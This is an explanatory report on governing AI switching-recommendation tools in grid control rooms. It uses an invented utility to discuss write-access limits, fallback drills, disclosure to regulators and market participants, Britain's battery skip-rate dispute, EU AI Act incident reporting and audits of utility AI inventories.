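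A supplier may change an AI system without the grid operator asking, for example by updating a model on its own servers or adding AI to a device that had none when the operator bought it. CISA advises companies to negotiate contracts that disclose AI features and let the operator disable them, and to ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier. It also wants suppliers to tell customers when they find signs that an AI system may give improper advice. These warnings are particularly useful for rare errors, because a supplier with 20 customers may learn about a fault before any one of them could find it. The invented company's contract also prevents updates from taking effect until the company installs them.

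### Limits on write access

As more people use the tool, someone will propose connecting it to SCADA so that an operator can carry out a recommendation with one click. This would give the software write access, the ability to send or change commands. A fault in the tool, or an attacker who controlled it, could then trigger switching in all 12 areas.

CISA advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. It also prefers designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI system, and the AI system has no standing connection back into the control network. The invented company follows this advice. The tool reads a copy of the data and shows its recommendation on a separate screen, and the operator enters the command in the existing system.

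Operators can also make mistakes when they enter commands by hand. If they approved every recommendation and selected the wrong switch once in 10,000 times, they would make this mistake almost nine times a year across the 12 rooms, about as often as they would approve dangerous advice if they caught 90% of it. The company can reduce this risk without giving the tool write access by having SCADA send the operator's selection to the tool's screen before the operator confirms the command. The screen then turns red if the selection doesn't match the recommendation.

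CISA also recommends logging the AI under an identity separate from any user or machine. Investigators can then tell whether a person or the tool proposed an action, even if both use the same screen.

### Going back to an earlier version, or to none

When something goes wrong, the company can return to an earlier version of the tool (a rollback) or switch to its fallback. A rollback lets operators keep their usual screen, but if the fault is in the shared network data, the earlier version will repeat the mistake. The invented company therefore withdraws the tool and restores an earlier version only after engineers know the cause. It keeps that version running in shadow mode so that it still works when the engineers need it.

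CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for reverting to systems without AI, and including ways to bypass the AI in safety and incident procedures. In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act will require a deployer to suspend a high-risk system, and inform the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk covered by the Act. The same software runs in all 12 rooms, so a serious fault in one could require the company to withdraw it from all of them at once.

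A fallback that works in one control room may fail if 12 rooms use it at once. When one room turns down a power station by 200 MW to clear an urgent overload, staff can easily find replacement power elsewhere. But they would have to find 2,400 MW within minutes if all 12 rooms did this on the same stormy evening. The rooms also couldn't lend each other staff, because they would all need extra people at the same time.

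The company therefore holds two kinds of drill. Staff in each control room work one calm shift a month without the tool to stay in practice. Once a year, all the rooms take part in a simulated storm in which the tool stops without warning. Trainers record how long staff take to notice, how many overloads they clear in time and whether the replacement power would have been available. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors, such as voltage readings, so the drill can include a few faulty recommendations that staff can catch only by checking those readings. If a room's staff fail, they lose the tool until they pass, because staff who can't work without it have no fallback.

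### What delay costs

The tool would not be in live use in all 12 rooms until about 17 months after the pilot. If it saves £1 million a year in each room (an illustrative figure), the staged rollout would save about £12 million less than installing it everywhere at once.

Suppose an immediate rollout left the company no time to test and train everyone, so the catch rate stayed at 60% for a year instead of 90%. Operators would approve about 26 additional dangerous recommendations. If one in 50 of these caused a blackout costing £30 million, the expected cost would be about £16 million, which would justify the cost of the staged rollout. If only one in 100 did, the expected cost would be about £8 million, and on these figures alone the immediate rollout would be the better choice. Nobody knows the true proportion, and an expected cost gives no extra weight to a very large blackout, so a cautious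 company can reasonably choose the staged rollout even when its cost is close to the expected cost of the blackouts.

Waiting reduces the risk only if the company uses the time to prepare, for example by training the operators who were not in the pilot. Delay can also make the grid less safe. If operators searching by hand chose a dangerous action once in 5,000 times, they would make about 17 such mistakes a year in the same 87,600 situations, twice as many as with the tool at a 90% catch rate. The company should measure its current error rate before assuming that the old method is safer.

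British evidence suggests that pilots get stuck, though it doesn't show how many. The UK government lists the difficulty of moving from pilots to operational deployment among the constraints on AI in the energy system, along with poor data, uncertain governance and skills shortages. Faster deployment of proven AI is one of the four areas in which Yu's review makes recommendations. Her interim plan draws on more than 80 survey responses, four roundtables and over 40 interviews. These are informed opinions, but people who work on AI projects may be quicker to blame excessive caution than a weak product. *How can the energy sector leverage AI to deliver consumer benefits?* (2026), a paper from the British technology industry's trade body, techUK, is more optimistic and reports that publicly supported network projects are moving from pilots to wide deployment.

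Estimates of the benefits lost to delay vary in quality. The best is the £30 million a year that better solar forecasting reportedly saves NESO, because it comes from a tool in use. At that rate, each month of delay would have cost £2.5 million. NESO's untested estimate for combined switching actions is up to £75 million a year, so each month of delay would cost up to about £6 million. techUK also cites a NESO estimate that predictive maintenance could save the UK economy around £5.5 billion by 2030, but this concerns equipment repairs and is weak evidence of the value of control-room tools.

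Climate Action's *AI Emerges as Key Tool for Managing Britain’s Clean-Power Transition* (2026) cites a warning from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, that Britain's balancing costs could reach £8 billion a year by 2030. This figure is the total cost, not a potential saving. If switching tools saved 3% of it, the top of NESO's range, the benefit would be £240 million a year, so unnecessary delay would still be expensive.

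Tier 2 tools like the solar forecast have the strongest case for fast deployment. Running the new forecast beside the old one for a few months should be enough, and putting such a tool through all four gates would waste money that customers eventually pay. Switching tools should be deployed more slowly, but even there the obstacle may be the company's old telemetry rather than its caution. Liang Min, the managing director of Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, a grid research programme, also lists better data among the things the energy system needs to keep up with AI. Replacing a control room's faulty switch sensors could therefore speed up deployment more than removing a gate would.

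The invented company also sets a decision date for each gate, so a pilot can't continue merely because nobody wants to take responsibility for the next stage. By that date, whoever controls the gate must approve the next stage, end the project, or state in writing what evidence is missing and who will provide it.

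## Telling staff, regulators, market participants and customers

At each gate, the invented company also has to tell people outside the project what is about to change. A mistake involving the switching tool could affect neighbouring grid operators, power stations and customers who have never heard of it. Each group needs different information, and some of it would also help an attacker.

### Disclosure, explanation and performance

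A grid operator can tell people that it uses AI, why it made a particular decision, or how well the AI performs. A web page about the switching tool discloses its use. A wind farm that asks why the control room reduced its output at 14:10 on Tuesday, instead of rerouting the power, wants an explanation of one decision. A regulator that asks how many dangerous recommendations control room operators approved last year wants performance figures. The web page would not answer either question, and the yearly figures would not show whether the control room treated the wind farm correctly.

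Ofgem added a practice on organisational transparency to its guidance in May 2026, after workshops with the industry in January and February. It recommends that companies make named people responsible for checking and interpreting AI results, keep records of the basis for AI decisions, and give users a way to escalate results that look incorrect, biased or opaque. Companies should also tell people about their use of AI in clear terms that suit the context.

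Appendix 6 of the guidance describes transparency as responsible disclosure of how a company uses AI, including what the system can and can't do, where its data come from and which factors led to a recommendation. Explainability means giving each audience an explanation it can follow, so that people affected by an output can understand and challenge it. Companies don't necessarily have to disclose proprietary code or datasets.

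In its passage on grid management, Ofgem refers to a "duty to be transparent about adjustments" when AI influences how a company buys and distributes flexible energy. The passage doesn't name a licence condition behind this duty, so a company's lawyers would have to find one. It does indicate that the company should record what the AI changed. A log entry showing only that an operator approved recommendation 4,127 would omit this. A better entry would show that the operator had planned to pay a wind farm to cut output by 80 MW, and that the tool proposed opening a switch instead.

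Neither the practice nor the appendix calls for companies to publish how often their AI is wrong. This is a serious gap, because a company could follow both and still leave customers unable to tell whether the tool works.

### What each audience can do with the information

The invented company chooses what to tell each audience by asking what that audience could do with it.

| Audience | Pilot in one room | Wide deployment | What they can do |
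|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operators | A briefing before the first shift on limits, known faults and how to refuse | The same for everyone, plus a handover note for each new version or fault | Check, reject or suspend |
| Their representatives | A meeting about workload and what the company records | A meeting before each gate, with staffing plans | Negotiate staffing and the use of records |
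| Executives | One page a month | The same, with figures for each room | Fund repairs, delay or stop |
| Regulator | The test plan and stopping rules | Results before the last gate, then yearly | Question, inspect or enforce |
| Adjoining grid operators | Start date, switches near the boundary and a direct telephone number | The same for every boundary, plus the supplier's name | Study the effects and object to a switch |
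| Generators and batteries | A general notice | Dispatch rules, statistics and reasons on request | Plan and challenge decisions |
| Customers | A web page | The same page with results | Ask questions or complain |
| Emergency services | Nothing new, unless outage plans change | Updated outage plans and a joint exercise | Prepare for a larger outage |

The company tells operators about new faults at shift handover because someone returning from leave on a Friday night may not have read Monday's email. The tool records every approval and rejection, so operators' representatives will want to know whether managers can use those records in decisions about pay or discipline.

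If the tool is high-risk, Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an employer to inform affected workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace. The article doesn't set a minimum notice period or give workers a right to refuse the tool, though national law may also require consultation. The invented company tells workers and their representatives eight weeks ahead, while it can still change the shift plan.

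Executives need figures that could change their minds. If operators approved two dangerous recommendations in one month in the control room with the oldest telemetry, a green light on a dashboard would hide it. If the monthly page shows that result beside the cost of replacing the room's sensors, executives can decide whether to replace them.

When a switch moves, adjoining grid operators need to know at once, whether or not AI suggested the move, because it changes power flows in their own areas. They also need to know if AI was involved, because a neighbour that uses the same supplier may have the same fault, and a telephone call could prevent a second failure. Emergency services need to know how large an outage could be and how long it might last, but they rarely need to know about the AI. Wide deployment may change both the size and the length of outages if a single fault could affect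 several areas.

In the EU, providers also have to register high-risk systems before releasing them. Most systems on the Annex III list go into an EU database, but critical infrastructure systems are registered nationally, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*, which reproduces the rules as amended in July 2026. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that these include safety components in electricity supply. A provider that uses one of the Article 6(3) exceptions still has to register its system in the EU database. Customers who find nothing in the EU database therefore can't conclude that their grid operator has no high-risk AI.

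Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI, but it excludes critical infrastructure. To get an explanation, the wind farm would have to rely on market rules, its contract or the company's own policy.

### What 36 customers told Ofgem

The best available evidence on what British customers want to know is Ofgem's *Understanding consumer attitudes on AI use in the energy sector* (2024). The research agency Thinks Insight & Strategy held three two-hour workshops of 12 people each in June 2024, in Watford, in Wrexham and online for people in Scotland. Fourteen of the 36 participants were on the Priority Services Register, which offers extra help to customers in vulnerable situations, and six had low confidence in using technology.

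The participants discussed 12 scenarios, most of them about energy suppliers, covering bills, complaints, tariffs and smart meters. In the only network scenario, they imagined AI that made the grid more reliable, efficient and sustainable. They readily accepted it, assuming that it would lower bills and make better use of renewable energy. But they worried about hacking and about failure, which one participant in Wales said would be "catastrophic", and they wanted human checks at every stage.

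Participants wanted to be able to opt out of uses such as dynamic pricing, but did not expect to opt out of AI in networks. Most thought companies had a duty to be open about using AI, especially in customer service and emails. Some, mainly people who were older or less confident with technology, said a reminder at every interaction would worry them more. Participants preferred a web page for anyone who wanted to know more, rather than messages sent to every customer.

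Ofgem calls these findings indicative because the sample was small. They are even weaker as evidence about grid operation. Participants covered twelve scenarios in two hours, which left at most ten minutes for each, and the network scenario described only the intended benefits, with no mention of a control-room operator, switching errors or error rates. Participants had no view on whether AI made an outage more or less likely than manual operation did. Their wish for human checks at every stage is therefore a general preference, and a grid operator can't infer from it whether customers would accept automatic responses in the seconds after a power station fails.

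The research supports using a web page for routine notice of the switching tool, but it doesn't show what customers would want to hear after the tool contributed to a blackout.

### The dispute over skipped batteries

Firms that earn money from grid operation want far more detail than the workshop participants did. In Great Britain, battery owners have spent several years asking why the control room passes over their batteries.

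The dispute concerns the Balancing Mechanism, the market in which NESO pays generators and batteries to change their output. An offer is a price for supplying more power, and a bid is a price for supplying less or absorbing more. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as an instruction sent at a higher price than an available alternative. For example, if NESO accepts a gas plant's offer of £95 per megawatt-hour when a battery has offered £80 (illustrative prices), it has skipped the battery. NESO may have had a good reason, such as a line limit or the battery having only ten minutes of charge left, but the battery's owner can see only that it lost the sale.

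In September 2023, NESO's predecessor hired the consultancy LCP Delta to look into the complaints. LCP Delta (2024) found that published data explained some of the skips but left many unexplained. According to the trade publication Current±, battery developers including Zenobē, Eelpower, Harmony Energy and Field then wrote to the government and the grid operator. After a meeting with chief executives in October 2024, NESO promised four actions. NESO's *Battery storage* lists them as an updated dispatch algorithm, more control-room resource, new transparency tools, and publication of LCP Delta's definition and full report.

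The definition mattered because people were using one term for very different measures. NESO now publishes two rates that divide the same skipped volume by different totals. The first uses all balancing actions, and the second uses only actions taken to balance energy, leaving out those taken for reasons such as line limits. As an illustration, if NESO skips 200 MWh and takes 1,000 MWh of actions, 500 MWh of them to balance energy, the first rate is 20% and the second is 40%.

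NESO reported late in 2024 that skip rates for batteries from January to July had been 81% for offers and 77% for bids on LCP Delta's energy-only measure. NESO's own first result, which covered all technologies and all actions over a few days in November, was 20–25% for offers and 25–30% for bids. A battery owner could therefore quote 81% while NESO quoted 20%, and both would be genuine skip rates. Modo Energy (2025), an energy data company, shows that a single exclusion, of volumes NESO could not have used because of timing or constraints, cut the all-actions rate for battery bids from 82% to 38%.

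Since December 2024, NESO has published daily data showing the rates for each half-hour, the units that were cheap enough to use in each five-minute period, and the reasons for excluding others. It also answers questions at a weekly forum and invites firms to visit the control room. It can't calculate comparable rates for earlier periods because it did not store some of the data. The invented company should keep the inputs to its decisions so that it can explain them later.

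Skip rates fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December, according to *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* by Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations. The improvement was smaller for the firms that complained. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* puts the battery rate at 47% in January and 42% in December. That rate has since fallen further. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that it averaged 38% in the first half of 2026, down from 49% a year earlier.

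NESO estimates that energy skips cost £2.9 million a month, or about £35 million a year. That is 1.4% of its £2.5 billion balancing bill, so the dispute matters more to battery owners than to most customers. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) repeated the cost calculation and matched NESO's results exactly, but did not check how NESO had worked out which units were available and cheap enough to use.

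### Did AI skip the batteries?

NESO does not attribute any skips to AI in its published explanations. Engineers issue the instructions using the Open Balancing Platform, which can send hundreds at once to batteries and small units. NESO says the platform optimises these instructions but does not mention a learned model. It plans to add an AI scheduling adviser to the platform, but this isn't due until 2027.

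In a research project, NESO plans to use machine learning to help explain skips afterwards. It plans to train models to predict how many instructions the control room will issue and for how much energy, and then examine which factors affect the predictions most. It chose this indirect method because engineers issue too many instructions in a shift to investigate each one. Dyke puts the total for June 2026 at over 200,000. The project team considered language models too immature for this kind of data.

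This kind of model can find patterns, but it can't establish why an engineer made a given choice. Suppose it finds that skips increase on windy nights. Line limits may rule out more batteries on those nights, or engineers may have too many instructions to send. Both would produce the same prediction, but the first may be unavoidable, while the second calls for better software or more staff. With only 20 switching recommendations a day in each room, the invented company can avoid this uncertainty by asking the operator to select a reason when making each decision.

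Even a correct explanation can be hard for an affected firm to accept. Consider a battery that can export 50 MW for two hours, in an area with too much power for six hours. The control room can pay the battery £20 per megawatt-hour not to export, or pay a generator £40 per megawatt-hour to turn down (illustrative prices). In any one half-hour the battery is cheaper, at £500 rather than £1,000. But a battery that is held back stays charged and remains ready to export, so the control room has to pay it in all 12 half-hours, which costs £6,000. If the control room lets the battery export instead, it is empty after four half-hours, and turning the generator down for those two hours costs £4,000. This cheaper plan still counts as skipping the battery, because the calculation assesses each five-minute period separately.

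NESO calls this repetitive re-trading. Its proposed remedies include turning down generation before storage and limiting how often it dispatches a battery during a constraint. A consultation on them runs from 29 October to 26 November 2026. Publishing the general rule in advance seems fairer than defending each decision afterwards, because battery owners can then object before the rule costs them money.

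### What a grid operator can disclose safely

NESO still withholds some information that battery owners want. It does not publish its data on line constraints, citing their sensitivity and REMIT, the rules against insider trading and manipulation in wholesale energy markets. Someone who learned early that a line was about to reach its limit could trade on that knowledge, so a grid operator can't privately explain a live constraint to one firm. Clauses in older contracts also prevent NESO from publishing data on certain pumped-storage services. The invented company can avoid this by settling what it may publish before it signs a contract.

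Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. A list of the switches the tool relies on and the substations that often report false switch positions would show an attacker where a small change to the data could do the most damage. Even error rates for each control room could reveal which one has the worst sensors. But companies can use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results, and outsiders can't easily tell when they are doing so.

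The invented company deals with this by giving the regulator a confidential record of everything it withholds from the public.

| Information | Public | Affected firm | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the company uses the tool, and who decides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of recommendations, dangerous ones and dangerous approvals | Company total, twice a year | Company total, twice a year | By room, every month |
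| Reasons for one decision | General rules only | Its own case, once the information has no trading value | Full record |
| Switch names, line limits and weak sensors | No | No | Yes |
| Other firms' contract terms | No | No | Yes |
| Supplier's code | No | No | If an investigation needs it |

If a company publishes only a total, customers can't see whether their own area is worse than average, so the regulator's access to the room figures matters more. An affected firm that can't see a line limit could likewise ask the regulator to check whether the limit justified the decision.

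The company should also publish its errors with a fair comparison. Suppose the software made 88 dangerous recommendations in a year, of which operators rejected 79 and approved nine. The headline "Software gave 88 dangerous instructions" would be misleading, especially if searching by hand would have led to 17 dangerous actions. But the company has to show how it estimated the 17, since it could excuse almost any result with a made-up baseline.

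### Communication after an incident

The company has time to explain how the tool works in a routine notice, but after an incident it first has to tell people what they need to know to prevent further harm. The invented company does this in the earlier example, where an operator approves a recommendation based on a false switch position and 40,000 customers lose power.

| Time | Who hears | What the company tells them |
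|---|---|---|
| Within 5 minutes | All 12 control rooms and adjoining grid operators | Which switch moved, and that staff must stop using the tool |
| Within 30 minutes | Emergency services and customers | Which areas have no power, where to get help, and when to expect an update |
| The same day | Executives, the regulator, the supplier and workers' representatives | What the company knows, what it doesn't, and whether other rooms run the same version |
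| After the investigation | Everyone affected | What went wrong, what the company has changed, and whether the tool is back in use |

The control rooms should hear first because the other 11 may be about to make the same mistake. In 2003, FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that its servers had failed but didn't tell the control room. Customers without power gain little from hearing about AI in the first half-hour.

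Early statements should not blame either the software or the operator. In this case, "AI error" would leave out the faulty sensor, and "human error" would leave out the display that made the recommendation look correct. If a journalist asks whether AI played a part, the company should confirm that the operator was using the tool and explain that it doesn't yet know whether this caused the outage. Denying that AI played a part and correcting the statement a week later would do more damage.

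From December 2027, the AI Act will add legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents if the tool is high-risk. The law firm Freshfields explains that an incident is serious if a high-risk system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

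Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that the provider must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. Jones Walker puts the deadline at two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident. The compliance vendor Standard Intelligence links the two-day limit to disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is ten days for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. The Act lets the provider submit an incomplete report first and finish it later. A grid operator that bought the tool must inform the provider immediately and then the authority.

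Human approval would not remove the duty to report. Standard Intelligence gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient by relying on an incorrect AI analysis. This counts as an indirect serious incident even though the doctor made the decision. The same reasoning would apply to an operator who approves a bad switching action.

It is less clear which deadline applies to the outage affecting the 40,000 customers. If power returns after three hours, the disruption was serious but hardly irreversible. The damaged transformer might still count as serious harm to property, which would give the provider 15 days to report. Preparing for the two-day limit is safer because it avoids having to decide what counts as "irreversible" while crews are restoring power.

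The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template that companies can use to practise reporting. In August 2026, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft. The draft covers overlaps with other EU reporting duties, so a grid operator should find out beforehand which authority needs which report.

### Two notices for the switching tool

The invented company puts the following notice on its website before the pilot's live stages. All the details are illustrative.

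> **Testing AI in our northern control room**
>
> From 1 March, staff in our northern control room will test software that uses AI to suggest which switches to open or close when a power line could become overloaded. A qualified member of staff decides whether to follow each suggestion. The software can't operate switches. We have already checked 3,500 suggestions that the software made using live data, before anyone could act on them. None was dangerous, but this doesn't prove that the software is always right. Engineers will check every suggestion during the trial, and we will stop the trial if staff follow one that leaves the grid insecure. You don't need to do anything. If we turn the software off, staff will look for switching actions themselves, as they do now. We will publish the results here by 31 December, even if we decide not to continue.

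The company issues the second notice when the tool goes live in all 12 rooms. By then, figures from live use can replace most of the description of the company's tests.

> **How we use AI in our control rooms**
>
> Staff in all 12 control rooms now use AI software that suggests switching actions. They decide whether to follow each suggestion, and the software still can't operate switches. Over the past six months, it made 21,900 suggestions in six control rooms. Our checks found that 22 were dangerous. Staff rejected 20 and followed two. Neither interrupted anyone's supply, and we have corrected the cause of both. We estimate that staff working without the software would have chosen a dangerous action about four times in the same situations, as explained on the page below. A fault could affect several control rooms at once, so we limit how much generation can depend on the software's suggestions,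 and we practise working without it. For security reasons, we don't publish switch names or the limits of individual lines, but the regulator can see them. Owners of power stations and batteries can ask our market team why we changed their output, and we will reply within ten working days. We update the figures on this page every six months and report any serious incident here.

The company should keep the sentence about the two dangerous suggestions that staff followed, even though its communications team may want to cut it. An investigation or a former employee could reveal them later, and readers would then have reason to doubt the rest of the page. Control-room operators get a separate notice with the information the public page leaves out, including the current software version, its known faults and the telephone number for suspending it.

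## What audits and reviews find utilities doing

Engineers at the invented company check every recommendation from its switching tool, so the company can publish how often the tool is wrong. Much less is known about real utilities, the companies that supply electricity, gas or water. Regulators have only recently begun to ask which AI systems utilities use, and most of the answers come from the utilities themselves or from firms trying to sell to them.

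### New York and Connecticut ask for inventories

On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, ordered electric, gas and water companies to report on their use of AI. The order, titled "Order Initiating Proceeding", opens an inquiry. Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, but the commission can't have findings until the first reports arrive, which should be by about 16 November.

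According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, which reprints Walton's article, each utility has 60 days to file "a complete inventory" of its AI uses and disclose its policies, procedures and protocols. The commission will then compare these with "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". Its concerns include false output, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year, and that the commission will use the reports to decide what further regulation is needed.

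The utilities' first replies were brief. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. National Grid told WXXI News that it was reviewing the inquiry and would provide the inventory. The regulators mention other uses, such as predicting outages and analysing drone data to manage trees near power lines. Neither the utilities nor the regulators mention a tool that recommends actions to control-room operators, but press statements don't reliably show which tools a company uses.

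Even complete inventories may be hard to compare, because the order defines AI broadly. Any machine-based system counts if it can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set. The EU's definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people, but the New York definition quoted by Utility Dive has no such exclusion. One utility could list its ordinary contingency analysis, which predicts overloads, while another leaves it out.

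New York's government has had a similar problem with its own agencies. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, reports that only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies publicly reported AI that could "directly impact the public", which raised concerns that the state's guidelines were too ambiguous. In New York City, the state comptroller found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance in 2023. Three years later, the city had only partially carried out his recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Because the comptroller's office is outside the city's administration, its audit is stronger evidence than a company's account of itself. However, it covers city agencies, not utilities, and shows only how slowly an organisation may act on such findings.

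Connecticut is at an earlier stage. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, have petitioned the utility regulator for an inquiry. They want details of each AI system, the level of human oversight, the governing protocols and the outside vendors involved. Tong says his office knows that utilities use AI but that the extent isn't public. Keller's *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (2026) notes that the petition cites Avangrid's and Eversource's own public statements about adopting AI tools.

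### What the British review heard

Yu's review of AI in Britain's electricity networks collected more evidence than either state has so far, but nearly all of it is opinion. About 80 responses came from two surveys, one of technology providers and research organisations and the other of utilities and network organisations. Yu doesn't give the split in her interim plan, so it's unclear how many responses came from companies that run a grid. The roundtables and interviews added expert views on topics such as incentives and the use of AI agents in grid management.

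Yu lists grid operation first among the most prominent current uses of AI, followed by maintenance, planning and market mechanisms. She gives no percentages and doesn't specify how much authority the software has. "Operating" the grid could mean anything from forecasting demand to controlling batteries automatically. NESO's more detailed documents describe forecasting tools in routine use and recommendation tools still in design, so AI in the control room is more likely to be forecasting than controlling equipment. Yu also describes the use of AI as "partial rather than systemic".

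Her most useful finding about barriers is that a single company usually bears the cost and risk of an AI project, while the benefits spread across the whole system. Suppose a tool costs a network company £2 million a year and saves £5 million, of which the company keeps 20% (illustrative figures). The company loses £1 million a year, although the country gains £3 million overall. A pilot can therefore succeed technically and still not be rolled out, and more testing would not fix this.

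Yu reports that companies may avoid even mature technology because they don't know how to test, validate and monitor it. DNV's *Managing AI system risk within energy networks through digital trust* similarly lists low confidence in data quality, model behaviour and governance among the main reasons digital and AI projects remain pilots. DNV sells assurance, meaning evidence that a system works as it should, so it gains if companies check more, while the technology suppliers among Yu's respondents may gain if companies check less. The agreement between DNV and Yu makes the claim somewhat more credible, but neither measures how many projects stopped for this reason.

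The review is independent of the grid companies but less independent of the policy of promoting AI, since the UK government commissioned it from its own AI Champion and described AI's "transformative potential" in the terms of reference. Yu had instructions to assess risks as well as benefits, and she does name risks. Still, her list of obstacles is more reliable than any impression that the tools facing them are ready. Her final report also recommends a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network, according to Xinhua. Such a centre could produce the comparative test results that the surveys lack.

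### Three AI Reg Labs, none on live grid operation

Ofgem's AI Reg Labs are discussions with a panel of experts, so they show what companies and experts worry about. *AI Reg Lab October 2025* (2025) covers two hypothetical uses: a customer-service chatbot that would identify vulnerable people and a machine-learning tool for infrastructure planning. Participants asked for human oversight, audit trails and a "kill-switch". They also warned against developing AI in isolated teams.

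The February 2026 lab examined an actual pilot in which a company wanted to use generative AI to organise its old equipment records and fill the gaps, partly with synthetic data (artificial records made to resemble real ones). Although this is asset management, a mistake could still reach the control room. If the software wrongly estimated the thermal limit of an old line and someone later copied that estimate into the network data, the switching tool and the separate study would share the same error. Ofgem reports that participants wanted companies to keep authoritative data distinguishable from AI inferences, with confidence levels and a record of every change. An engineer could then find the estimate before the error caused a problem in hot weather.

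Participants in the third lab, on 8 July 2026, discussed investment and capital allocation. They agreed that people must remain accountable for such decisions, and that nobody should rely on a recommendation for a major investment if they can't explain or challenge it. They also wanted governance to cover how people review, challenge, approve and document recommendations, as well as how the model performs. The governance point applies equally to switching, but the first two are harder to follow in a control room with 15 minutes to clear an overload than in a boardroom, where a decision can wait a week.

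The labs are weak evidence of normal practice because the companies volunteered and nobody inspected a working control room. A company that wants its plans examined may be more careful than one that doesn't. Ofgem publishes anonymised summaries and states that the views in them are the participants' rather than its own.

### Answers to Ofgem's questions on assurance

Ofgem began a wider inquiry in June 2026 with its call for input on AI assurance, which closed on 12 August. Early conversations with the industry had suggested that companies differed in maturity, had few ways to monitor AI in real time, and lacked a shared view of how much evidence was enough. Some also seemed to have trouble fitting AI into their existing safety procedures. Ofgem calls these possible challenges and proposes no new requirements.

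The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, gave the most informative response on actual practice. Its *Ofgem AI Assurance Call for Input* draws on a roundtable with internal audit leaders and audit committee members from the energy sector. Some described AI policies, registers, governance committees and risk assessments. Others were still trying to find out where their companies used AI. They worried about "shadow AI", which staff use outside the approved process, and about AI inside products bought for another purpose. A company may rely on an output without realising that AI influenced it.

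Internal auditors usually see more of a company than an outside consultant does, and they had little to gain by admitting they couldn't find the company's AI. But the Chartered IIA doesn't say how many people attended or how many of their companies run grids. It also wants Ofgem to recognise internal audit as a critical source of assurance. That would bring its members more work, so its proposed remedy is less persuasive than its evidence of confusion.

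Frontier Economics mainly argues that the existence of human review doesn't show that the review works, because reviewers may defer to the software, share its biases, or lack the time, information or authority to intervene. It suggests that companies test what human involvement changes, using measures such as near misses, limit breaches, override frequency and successful fallback. It acknowledges the limits of its evidence and doesn't present its discussions with companies as proof of industry practice.

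The only percentages come from *Energy insights* (2026), a survey by the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton. In it, 74% of energy leaders say that AI controls exist but the evidence for them is fragmented. Boards at 64% of the companies have made AI risk part of their regular oversight, yet only 17% of leaders say their organisations are ready for an independent audit of AI governance. If both figures describe the same companies, at least 47% have a board that oversees AI risk but are not ready for such an audit. Respondents judged their own readiness, and Grant Thornton sells help with these problems. The survey also covers energy companies in general, so the figures may not hold for grid operators.

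### How an auditor would test the switching tool

The invented company orders an audit six months after the switching tool goes live in all 12 control rooms. The independent engineer can't lead it, because that would mean auditing the tier and approval gates they had already reviewed. The company appoints an internal auditor from another department and hires an outside grid engineer for the technical tests. The Chartered IIA says internal auditors shouldn't duplicate the technical validation of a model.

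The auditors look for seven things. Each can exist on paper without doing its job.

| Item | On paper | How it can fail | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Name, version, purpose and location | The supplier has added a feature that nobody listed | Compare the entry with the software running in three rooms |
| Named owner | The head of operations | The person named left in March, or needs permission to stop the tool | Ask the owner which version is running and what went wrong last |
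| Risk record | Failure modes, controls and a signature | Staff wrote it after the decision, or never tried the controls | Stall a test copy and see whether the monitor raises an alarm |
| Override log | Every approval and rejection | Operators approve without checking | Match decisions with engineers' later verdicts and the time taken |
| Measured catch rate | 90% in the simulator | The test used volunteers or an older version | Test randomly chosen operators with new errors |
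| Fallback drill | A date, an attendance list and a pass | Staff knew the date and the exercise was easy | Run a drill without warning, in the simulator, with a night shift |
| Notices sent | A copy of each notice and a delivery receipt | Nobody read it, or the telephone number has changed | Ring the number, and ask operators to name a known fault |

The inventory needs a second test, because checking its entries can't reveal which systems are missing. Suppose managers have listed 30 AI systems. The auditors ignore the list and search supplier contracts and network traffic, where they find 20 systems, 15 of them on the managers' list and five new. If the two searches are independent, the total is roughly 30 × 20 / 15 = 40. Together the searches have found 35, so about five systems are probably still missing. The real number may be higher, because AI hidden inside an ordinary product is easy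 to miss in both searches.

The override log is the easiest record to misread, because the override rate can look reassuringly steady even after operators stop catching dangerous recommendations. Frontier Economics includes override frequency among its measures. Suppose, as before, that one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, and operators reject 5% of the sound ones and 90% of the dangerous ones. One control room would then log about 371 rejections a year. If its operators caught none of the dangerous recommendations, the total would fall only to about 365, while chance alone typically moves it by about 19. The combined log from all 12 rooms would fall by 79 rejections a year, but chance typically moves it by about 65, so the drop could go unnoticed there too.

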